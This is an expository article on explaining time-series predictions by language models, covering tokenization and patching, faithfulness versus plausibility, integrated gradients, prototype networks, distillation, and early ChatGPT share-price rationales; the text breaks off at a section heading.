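# Explaining Language-Model Predictions on Time Series with Prototypes, Gradients and Distillation

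## How language models predict time series, and what counts as explaining a prediction

A time series is a record of one or more quantities in time order, such as a heart trace, a share price or the hourly air pressure at an airport. In *A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace prediction from such records back to ancient Egypt, where observations of the Nile's rise and fall guided farming. People mostly used statistical models for prediction until neural networks became practical. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models, which are large neural networks trained on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Forecasting means predicting the next values of a series, and classification means assigning the series to a category, such as a normal or an abnormal heartbeat. A language-model forecaster is a system that uses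 a pretrained language model for either task.

People who act on a forecast often need a reason for it. Ye and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that sets prices from a demand forecast and has to justify them to regulators and customers. A rationale is a reason for one particular prediction, given in words, scores or examples. Language models seem well suited to supplying rationales because they write fluent text, but researchers have often failed to distinguish writing a fluent rationale from reporting what produced the prediction.

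### A rain forecast

Predicting rain in New York City is a small example that makes the methods concrete. In *TimeCAP*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected hourly weather readings for the city from October 2012 to November 2017 and divided them into 1,884 cases. Each case contains 24 hours of temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind speed and wind direction, or 120 numbers in all. The model must use these to predict whether it will rain in the next 24 hours. Rain followed in only 24.26% of the cases, so a model that always predicted a dry day would be right about three-quarters of the time but would never identify a rainy case. The usual score is therefore the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen rainy case a higher rain score than a randomly chosen dry one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

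Each case also comes with a weather report that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote from the same 120 numbers. The report adds no new observations, only GPT-4's background knowledge of weather and its choice of words. For example, GPT-4 may describe a drift of two millibars as "relatively stable" pressure, and a model that reads only the report then cannot recover the exact figure.

### Numbers as text

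The most direct method is to put the numbers into a prompt. PromptCast, an early system of this kind, fills in a sentence template. *Large Language Models for Time Series*, by Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues, reproduces a template for temperature that gives a region's average temperature on each day of a period and then asks for the temperature on the next day. For the rain task, the prompt would list the 24 readings of each quantity and then ask whether it will rain. The model's continuation of the prompt is its prediction.

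Time series are difficult for language models because of how the models take in numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, and common tokenizers split numbers without regard to place value. A pressure of 1013 might become "101" and "3", while 1009 becomes "100" and "9" or stays whole. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMTime, a method that works around this. It rescales the series, fixes the number of decimal places, drops the decimal point, puts a space between digits so that each becomes its own token, and separates time steps with commas. The series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes "1 2, 1 2 3, 1 2 3 0, 1 2 3 0 0". To forecast, the model assigns a probability to every possible next digit, and the program draws one, appends it and repeats. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

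In Gruver and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 matched or beat purpose-built forecasting models without training on the series they were predicting. GPT-4 could do worse than the older GPT-3, partly because of how it tokenizes numbers. Tokenization, which users never see, can therefore change a forecast, and an explanation based on the weather would leave it out.

### Patches as vectors

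The other main arrangement converts the series directly into vectors instead of writing the numbers out as text. This is possible because a language model turns every token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and its layers work only on vectors.

The usual way is patching. Take the humidity record alone, with length L = 24 hours. Choose a patch length P and a stride S, the distance from the start of one patch to the start of the next. Repeat the final reading S times at the end of the record, then slide a window along it. The number of patches is

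N = ⌊(L − P)/S⌋ + 2.

With eight-hour patches starting every four hours, N is ⌊16/4⌋ + 2 = 6. A small trainable layer turns each patch of eight readings into a vector of the size the language model expects, and the six vectors enter the model in place of six words. Another small layer converts the model's output into future values or, in the rain task, into scores for "rain" and "not rain". Many systems run the five quantities through the model separately and combine them only at the end.

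Training changes the language model between those two layers little or not at all. Jiang, Pan and colleagues describe the common approach in *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Large Language Models*. GPT4TS (also called One Fits All) freezes the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, which hold most of what the model learned from text, and trains only the normalization layers and the vectors that mark position. Other systems add small trainable matrices beside the frozen ones. *Time-LLM* (2023) leaves the language model unchanged and converts the series into inputs it can process.

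Neither arrangement is clearly better at predicting rain. In Lee and colleagues' New York results, LLMTime reached an AUROC of 0.657 and PromptCast 0.365, which is worse than guessing. GPT4TS scored 0.606 and Time-LLM 0.699. PatchTST, which has no language model and was trained only on the weather series, scored 0.675. Forecasters at this level are often wrong, so an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

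### Models pretrained on series

A time series foundation model has the architecture and training method of a language model but is trained on time series instead of text. TimesFM, from Google, takes patches (runs of consecutive values) as input. Chronos, from Amazon, sorts values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. These models can forecast series they were not trained on, as prompted language models can.

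Language models that read a series as text now compete with time series foundation models on the same tests. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 forecasting tasks from simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks, each with outside factors that drive the target. Its skill score is the relative improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the series as text, scored 72.5% and 70%, while the best time series foundation models scored 61 to 65%. Every model did much worse when the outside factors took values beyond the range in the history. A rationale that states a general law, such as "higher demand raises the load", may therefore overstate what the model has learned, if the model can apply the law only within that range.

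Findings about what drives TimesFM or Chronos apply to language-model forecasters only by analogy, unless someone has repeated the experiment on a language model. The two families have similar architectures and scores, but a language model was trained on many sentences that link falling pressure to storms, and it could answer "rain" because of the phrase "passing front" in a weather report. A model pretrained on series has no words, so it can't reach the answer this way.

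### What each arrangement lets an explainer do

The choice of arrangement determines which explanations are possible, largely because it determines whether gradients can be computed. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes, such as how much the rain score would change if the pressure at 3 p.m. were very slightly lower. Computing one requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an online interface do not usually give.

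| Arrangement | Can the model write reasons? | Are gradients available? | Does the user see only outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a prompt, closed model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Numbers in a prompt, downloadable model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patches fed to a frozen or lightly tuned language model | Normally no | Yes | No |
| Time series foundation model | No | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights | Only if the weights are closed |
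| Model trained to take series and answer in text | Yes | Yes, if the developer publishes the weights | Only if the weights are closed |

The entry in the third row is "normally no", even though these systems contain a language model, because the model's output layer now produces numbers or class scores. Ye and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting cannot draw a written explanation from such a model. Time series foundation models never learned language, so *Beyond Tokenization* (2026), a work on answering questions about series, leaves them out of its comparison. The last row holds the exceptions. *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (2025) describes ChatTS, Chat-TS and Time-MQA, which developers trained on questions and answers about series so that one model handles both series and language.

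Gradients also mean something different in the second row. When a pressure reading enters as digits, the gradient measures how the prediction responds to a tiny shift in the vector for the token "3". No pressure corresponds to that shift, because the next possible token is "4". With a patch, the gradient still measures the response to a change in pressure, because a slightly lower pressure gives a slightly different patch.

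### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model output "rain" for a particular day. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all days, for example that it relies mostly on humidity and very little on wind direction. One does not follow from the other, since a model that relies mostly on humidity may still have output "rain" on that day because of a sudden drop in pressure.

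Explanations also differ in whether they are part of the model's computation or are produced afterward. Suppose a model stores several typical rainy and dry days, measures how closely today resembles each, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Those similarities are a built-in explanation, because the model uses them to make the prediction. TimeXL, which Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested on the same rain task, has a component of this kind. An after-the-fact explanation comes from analyzing a finished model, either by computing gradients or by fitting a simpler model to its outputs.

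In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against trusting a built-in explanation just because the model is called inherently interpretable. That claim still has to be tested. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some tokens more than others. Researchers at first treated the weights as a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. A written rationale fits neither category well. The same model produces the rationale and the prediction, often in the same reply, but nothing in the model's construction forces the text to describe how the prediction was computed.

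### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the model's output. Suppose the rationale for "rain" names humidity as the decisive factor. If swapping in the humidity record of a dry day changes the answer to "not rain", and the same swap for pressure changes nothing, that is evidence that the rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses information by simplifying and will fail on some input. Knowing where a method is faithful is more useful than showing that it sometimes fails. For example, a method might be reliable on days when a storm is plainly coming and unreliable on borderline days.

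Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it independently of whether the model was right or the explanation was faithful. Meteorologists who grade a model's rationales for its rain forecasts by how sensible they seem are measuring plausibility, no matter how expert they are. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

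Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this helpfulness utility and distinguishes it from the other two qualities. In a weather version of a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a program highlights random stretches of humidity and pressure whenever the forecast is correct, and random stretches of wind direction whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking humidity and pressure highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model made its forecasts.

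Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation that is itself a predictive model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. Suppose a short decision tree predicts rain whenever humidity is above 85% and pressure is falling, and it agrees with the language-model forecaster on 94 days out of 100. Its fidelity is 94%, whether or not it rained on those days. High fidelity is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because the inference assumes that models with the same predictions reach them for the same reasons. Humid air and falling pressure often occur together in New York, so a tree that splits on pressure can agree almost perfectly with a forecaster that uses only humidity. Jacovi and Goldberg point to experiments in which researchers trained models to mimic another model's predictions while giving different explanations for them.

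Heat maps, which colour each part of the input by its importance, assume that the parts contribute independently. This assumption fits weather data poorly. High humidity may matter a great deal when pressure is falling and very little when it is rising. Humidity at 3 p.m. is also nearly the same as at 2 p.m., so deleting one hour can leave the prediction unchanged even if the model depends on humidity throughout.

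### A sound argument for the wrong reason

An example from Lee and colleagues shows that GPT-4 can give sensible arguments for opposite predictions about the same day. They gave it a written report for one day in New York and asked for a prediction and a rationale. The report described humidity that rose overnight and then began to fall, steady pressure with slight fluctuations, and variable wind. From the report alone, GPT-4 predicted no rain, arguing that stable pressure and the absence of a dominant weather pattern made significant rain unlikely. When they added earlier reports and the weather that followed each one to the prompt, GPT-4 predicted rain. It cited the rising humidity and again the stable pressure, which it now said resembled the pressure on two earlier days that had ended in rain.

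Most readers would accept either rationale, and the same pressure record supports both. The added examples are the most likely cause of the change, and the second rationale at least mentions two of them. But neither rationale shows that pressure influenced the answer. Testing that would require rewriting the sentence about pressure, asking the model again many times, and counting how often its answer changed. The case study presents the rationales as interpretations and does not include this test.

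This gap can do harm. Suppose a patch-fed forecaster's rain score depends almost entirely on the last three hours of humidity, but a separate language model writes in its explanation to the user that pressure is falling and the wind has turned southerly, so a low-pressure system is approaching. The meteorology is sound and it rains that afternoon, but the explanation is false as an account of the forecaster. Sun lists unjustified confidence and hidden failures among the likely results of such explanations. If the humidity sensor later sticks at 95%, the forecaster will keep predicting rain every day, and a user who believed the explanation will check the barometer and find nothing wrong with it.

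## Gradient attribution, prototypes and distillation before language models, 2015–2022

Researchers developed gradient attribution, prototypes and distillation for image classifiers, speech recognizers and hospital risk models, before language-model forecasters existed. These models could not write a rationale, so an explanation had to come from the model's own computations or from a second model that resembled it. Distillation was originally a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models, while the other two methods were meant for explanation from the start.

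### From plain gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest gradient method, plain saliency, takes the gradient of the output with respect to every input value and displays the results as a heat map. The New York rain task has 120 gradients, one per reading. The idea comes from linear models, where an analyst multiplies each coefficient by the value of its input to see what that input added to the prediction. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

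Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how plain gradient saliency fails on a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency attributes nothing to x, even though x is the only input. The same failure can occur with a rain-forecasting model. If the model's score levels off once humidity passes 85%, the humidity gradient is zero on a day at 95%, and the heat map shows nothing for the humidity that produced the forecast.

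Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a whole route instead of taking it only at the end. The route starts at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything notable, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. For a model F, input x and baseline x′, the attribution of the i-th input value (its share of the credit for the output) is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

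As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front of it is the change in the i-th value from baseline to input. In the one-input network with baseline 0 and input x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

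The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the rain score is 0.8 today and 0.1 at the baseline, the 120 attributions sum to 0.7. Developers can check the calculation this way and add more points if the sum is wrong. But many different ways of dividing the credit give the same total, so completeness doesn't determine the individual attributions.

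### The choice of baseline

A function of two inputs shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. Let the rain score be f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ is humidity and x₂ is how fast the pressure is falling, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When both are 1, the score is 1. If either drops to 0, so does the score.

With the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until they reach 0.5, after which the gradient with respect to each input is 1. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the path, and because each input changes by 1, each has an attribution of 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), humidity is already at its final value, so its attribution is 0 whatever its gradient. Pressure rises from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 1 throughout, so its attribution is 1.

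| Baseline | Score at baseline | Credit to humidity (x₁) | Credit to falling pressure (x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): dry, steady pressure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0): humid, steady pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1): dry, falling pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All of these rows are correct. The first shows why the score is higher than on a dry, steady day, and the second shows why it is higher than on a humid, steady day. But a user who sees only the second heat map and isn't told the baseline will wrongly conclude that humidity played no part in the forecast, when the score would be 0 without the humidity.

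Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for an object recognizer. All three baselines in the table have scores near zero. The second criterion is hard to apply to weather, because there is no barometer reading that means "no signal". For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the words with vectors of zeros. They concede that this is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

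The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along that path. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, and later mathematicians have added further proofs in its favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs rule out certain errors, but they don't establish which comparison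 a forecaster's user should make.

Integrated gradients is perhaps most useful for finding faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the name "charles" pushed the network toward "yes or no". No expert would have thought that a sensible reason, so an explanation written to sound plausible would probably have left it out.

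### A benchmark with known answers

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not devise an experiment that distinguished a faulty explanation from a faulty model. The usual experiment deletes the input features with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using synthetic series. Each example had 50 quantities over 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The researchers first filled the cells with values from one of seven random processes, such as pure noise or a noisy sine wave. In most of the datasets, they then added 1 to every cell in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew where the signal was. The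 region could be a block in the middle, a block that moved from example to example, or a small area with fewer than 5% of the cells. Ten such layouts and seven processes made 70 datasets. When the researchers deleted a cell, they could replace it with a new value from the same process, so the altered series still looked like the training data.

They trained four kinds of network and reported results for those that classified more than 95% of cases correctly. They applied ten saliency methods to these networks, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and several that blank out or shuffle parts of the input, with random scores as a control. They measured precision (how much of the high saliency fell on informative cells) and recall (how much of the informative region the method picked out).

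The methods mostly found the right time steps but failed to find the right quantities within them. When one quantity scored high at a given step, nearly all the others did too. On the rain task, a heat map might correctly pick out 3 p.m. but highlight humidity, pressure and wind direction together, which would be little help to someone who suspects a faulty humidity sensor. For one network, an LSTM (which reads a series step by step and keeps a running memory), deleting the top-ranked input values did not clearly hurt accuracy more than deleting random ones.

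The table gives the combined precision and recall score for a network that slides filters along the series. Higher is better.

| Method | Block in the middle | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP (averages over many baselines) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradients with temporal saliency rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

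The last row is the researchers' own remedy, which masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For steps where the change passes a threshold, it then masks each quantity in turn and multiplies the two results. This raised the scores modestly, but it is slow. With 50 steps and 50 quantities, if five steps pass the threshold, one explanation takes 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 saliency calculations.

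Low recall can reflect the network rather than the method, since a network can classify correctly from only part of the region. Low precision is harder to attribute to the network, because the cells outside the region contain no information about the class. The same methods gave accurate maps when the network treated the grid as an image, or when there was only one quantity. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from combining time with several quantities, but do not identify the exact mechanism. A follow-up, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023), also found flaws in both gradient and perturbation methods. Time-aware versions of integrated gradients came later.

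### Prototypes from real cases

Prototype networks have their explanations built in. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet to identify birds roughly as a birdwatcher does, by noticing that this head looks like that head. A standard image network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch. The model also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a vector of the same size. For every prototype, ProtoPNet finds the closest patch and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity,

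s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when the patch nearly coincides with the prototype and close to zero when it is far away. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its score. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.499 and the wing matched a prototype wing with 4.392.

At first the prototypes are free vectors. Training pulls them toward patches from their own species and away from patches of others, but a free vector doesn't correspond to any image a user could look at. An earlier prototype network trained a decoder to draw its prototypes, but the drawings were unrealistic when the data were natural photographs. Chen and colleagues instead move each prototype onto the nearest patch vector from a real training image of the same species, so that patch can be shown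 to the user. They prove that if the move is small enough, confident correct predictions don't change. Across six underlying image networks, the prototype version lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and with two of them it was more accurate than the original.

Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, brought the idea to sequences in a project with two Bosch researchers. Their system, ProSeNet, uses an LSTM to compress a whole sequence into one vector e and compares it with each prototype vector pᵢ:

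aᵢ = exp(−‖e − pᵢ‖²).

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The weights that turn these similarities into class scores cannot be negative, so resembling a prototype can never lower a class's score. A penalty during training keeps the prototypes from becoming near-duplicates. Every four passes through the data, ProSeNet replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest real training sequence.

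One of its tests used heartbeats from electrocardiograms, with 87,000 beats for training and 21,000 for testing, sorted into five types. The final model had 23 prototypes, including a premature ventricular contraction, which is a strong early beat followed by a long pause. Two independent cardiologists confirmed that the model had learned meaningful patterns. The model's accuracy was 97.7%, against 98.0% for a similar network without prototypes. Its average precision over the beat types was lower, at 85.0% against 90.0%, but its average recall was higher, at 92.6% against 89.3%, so it missed fewer beats of a given type and raised more false alarms.

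Because each prototype is a real case, a user can edit the model without knowing how it works. A cardiologist who recognizes one prototype as a recording with a loose electrode could delete it, replace it with a cleaner example or add a new one. Training then resumes with the chosen cases held fixed, though the network may change how it represents them.

The evidence that editing prototypes helps comes from restaurant reviews. Ming and Qu showed people a review and asked which of three prototype reviews expressed the most similar sentiment. The majority chose the model's closest prototype in 61.8% of cases. After Ming and Qu revised 13 prototypes and removed five, the figure rose to 68.2%, with test accuracy almost unchanged. Individual participants agreed with the majority only 69.8% of the time, so there was little room for further improvement. This is good evidence that editing makes the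 comparisons more plausible to readers, but it may not extend to data such as heartbeats, which far fewer people can judge. TimeXL later combined prototypes of this kind with language models.

### When the network's idea of similarity differs from a person's

A prototype explanation shows the user two things that the network treats as alike because their vectors are close. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that things with close vectors may not look alike to a person. They altered bird photographs by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, too little to see, and searched for changes that made a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach better than its head. With one underlying network, they could displace at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of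 the test images they tried.

That experiment relied on an attacker, but the problem in their second one could arise by accident. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which look almost the same as the originals to a person. The trained model identified 80.2% of test birds when the test photographs had the same compression, but only 44.8% when they did not, because the network had learned to use traces of the file format. Its explanations still showed heads and wings, so they gave users no warning. Similarly, a heartbeat classifier trained on records from two hospitals with different recorders might match a beat to a prototype because of the recorder. Hoffmann and colleagues think the problem is worse in medicine, because people spot an absurd match between birds far more easily than one between scans.

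They also found that training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34%, but reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, largely fixed the second problem with little loss of accuracy, but this remedy works only if the developer already suspects compression.

A match between two patches does not show whether colour, shape or texture made them similar, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to each prototype that ProtoPNet has learned. PIP-Net, a later design, trains on two altered views of the same patch and pushes each patch toward exactly one prototype, so that prototypes correspond better to real parts of objects. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), PIP-Net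 has no explicit prototype vectors and skips the step that moves them onto training patches. It therefore lacks ProtoPNet's direct link between each prototype and one real case. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that still mixes throats and heads of different colours.

Experiments with people have been discouraging. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two prototype methods and two heat-map methods in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. People found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with their explanations, they picked the correct one only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity values and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which people differ widely. That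 is a fair criticism of the similarity ratings, but it does less to explain why people were convinced by explanations of wrong predictions.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on this family of networks in *This looks like what?* and described the mismatch between human and computed similarity as unresolved. Only four of the papers dealt with sequences, while 42 dealt with images. They also found it still unclear how to define and interpret a prototype for sensor data.

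### Distillation as compression

Averaging the predictions of several neural networks usually improves them, but running every network for each user takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) sought the same accuracy from a single network. They trained this network, the student, to imitate the averaged outputs of the group, the teacher.

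A teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct label does. In their example, an image recognizer gives a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. To make such small differences count in training, they soften the probabilities. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, its probability at temperature T is

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

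Suppose a heartbeat classifier has raw scores of 6 for a normal beat, 2 for an early beat from the upper chambers and −2 for one from the lower chambers. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and a student can now learn that this normal beat looks more like one abnormal type than the other. The student's training minimizes

L = w · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − w) · H(y, q(1)),

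where p is the teacher's output, q the student's, y the correct label and w a weight between 0 and 1. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The factor T² is there because softening shrinks the gradients of the first term by about that much. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight than the teacher.

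On handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's outputs at temperature T = 20. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. After one constant in its output layer was adjusted, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

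This kind of distillation does not explain a model's predictions. In the same work, a single speech recognizer learned from ten others and kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining them. It had about 85 million parameters, as many as each of the ten, and was no easier to interpret. A much smaller student would take less compute to run, but its weights would still not explain its predictions. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), which uses "distillation" more broadly, notes that Hinton and colleagues used the word only for compression.

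### Copies that people can read

When distillation is used for explanation, the student has to be a model that people can follow. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), an early example, trained deep networks on patient records from a children's intensive-care unit. It then fitted gradient boosting trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to the networks' predictions. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the trees matched the deep networks in predicting deaths and days without a ventilator. A doctor can follow any one of the trees, but the prediction is the sum of them all. The 2015 paper shows the most important trees and leaves extracting further decision rules to future research.

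Hinton returned to distillation, this time to make a network's decisions easier to explain. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, argue that these decisions are hard to explain because a network's knowledge is spread over many units in many layers, whereas a tree reaches its answer through a sequence of choices. Each branching point in their tree takes a weighted sum of the whole input and turns it into a probability of going one way or the other. Their tree generalized better than one trained directly on the data, but *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) notes that it was less accurate than the network. It is also harder to read than an ordinary decision tree, because for the rain task every branching point would have 120 weights instead of a rule such as "humidity above 85%".

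The copy's usefulness depends on how people use it. If a hospital makes its predictions with the tree, the path through the tree is the real reason for each prediction, and the hospital accepts some loss of accuracy. If it keeps the network and shows doctors the tree, the tree is a surrogate, a separate model used to explain the network. Whenever the two disagree, the doctor sees reasons for a prediction the network did not make.

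A surrogate can also explain just one prediction. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results. For one day's rain forecast, the weights would show which readings raised the score for weather close to that day's. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models whose gradients are unavailable. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can fail in the same way as plain saliency. If the rain score has levelled off and none of the altered days is dry enough to lower it, every copy gets the same score and the fitted weight for humidity is zero.

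## The first explanations of language-model forecasts, 2023–2024

Researchers could ask a language model for its reasons in the same prompt as the forecast, which was easier than using gradients, prototypes or surrogates. Two teams tried this on share prices in 2023. They reached different conclusions about how well the models forecast, and neither tested whether the reasons were faithful.

### Reasons written after the answer

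Xie, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The Wall Street Neophyte*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) whether a company's shares would rise or fall on the next trading day. They used three existing datasets of US-traded shares, each covering 38 to 87 companies. Each prompt contained up to ten days of price data in a table, plus tweets about the company from the same days. They asked for a single word, "Rise" or "Fall", in one version of the prompt, and for that word followed by a step-by-step explanation of the prediction in another.

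The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on each dataset.

| Method | BigData22 | ACL18 | CIKM18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on prices | 53.07 | 52.20 | 52.50 |
| SLOT, a specialized network using prices and tweets | 54.81 | 58.72 | 55.86 |
| ChatGPT, answer only | 53.13 | 50.38 | 55.43 |
| ChatGPT, answer followed by reasons | 48.44 | 51.34 | 48.28 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does worse than simple methods such as logistic regression. Its accuracy was lower than theirs on all three datasets only when the prompt asked for reasons. Its Matthews correlation, a measure that is 0 for guessing or for always predicting the more common outcome, stayed between −0.05 and 0.04 with every prompt.

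Xie and colleagues took the first token of each reply as the prediction. The model gave its reasons afterward, so they can't have influenced the prediction and at best describe how the model made it. The gap between the last two rows must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

Two of the printed replies are forecasts for shares in ABB, an engineering company, on the last day of 2015. ChatGPT predicted a rise both times, but the shares fell. In the reply based on prices alone, it wrote that the adjusted closing price had been "consistently increasing since December 16th", with a peak on December 23. But that column of the table holds daily percentage changes, not prices, and December 23 was the day of the largest gain. The shares fell 2.05% on December 17 and 1.30% the next day, and by December 30 they were back where they had started.

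In the reply that also drew on tweets, ChatGPT cited the columns "increase-in-5" to "increase-in-30", where the values grow with the number of days, as a sign of long-term growth. The names are misleading, because the columns seem to measure how far the recent average lies above the latest price. A high value therefore means that the shares have fallen. When ABB rose 1.86% on December 23, "increase-in-5" dropped from −0.16 to −1.99. ChatGPT also suggested that an investor's sale of ABB shares might have offset the bad news of an analyst's downgrade.

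These are poor reasons for buying shares, but they may still be faithful. If ChatGPT misread the columns and based its answer on the misreading, the rationale correctly describes how it reached that answer, even though it is wrong about ABB. Checking this would require changing the columns and asking again. The closest experiment in the study removed the tweets, which lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. Tweets therefore often helped, but the experiment did not test whether ChatGPT used a particular tweet in the way it described.

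Xie and colleagues value the explanations as an advantage over black-box methods, but call them shallow. They note that ChatGPT's explanations mentioned a downward trend but not that it might reverse, and classified tweets as good or bad news without addressing how strong the news was. They are judging how plausible the explanations are, and one of their own examples shows how unreliable such judgments can be. They print a prompt about UnitedHealth beside a reply about another company, PPL, and discuss the reply as if it concerned UnitedHealth. They repeat its statement that the daily highs point downward, although every daily high in the printed UnitedHealth data is positive. They probably mixed up the examples when preparing the table, but the reasons in the reply were generic enough for the error to go unnoticed.

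### A predicted news story as the explanation

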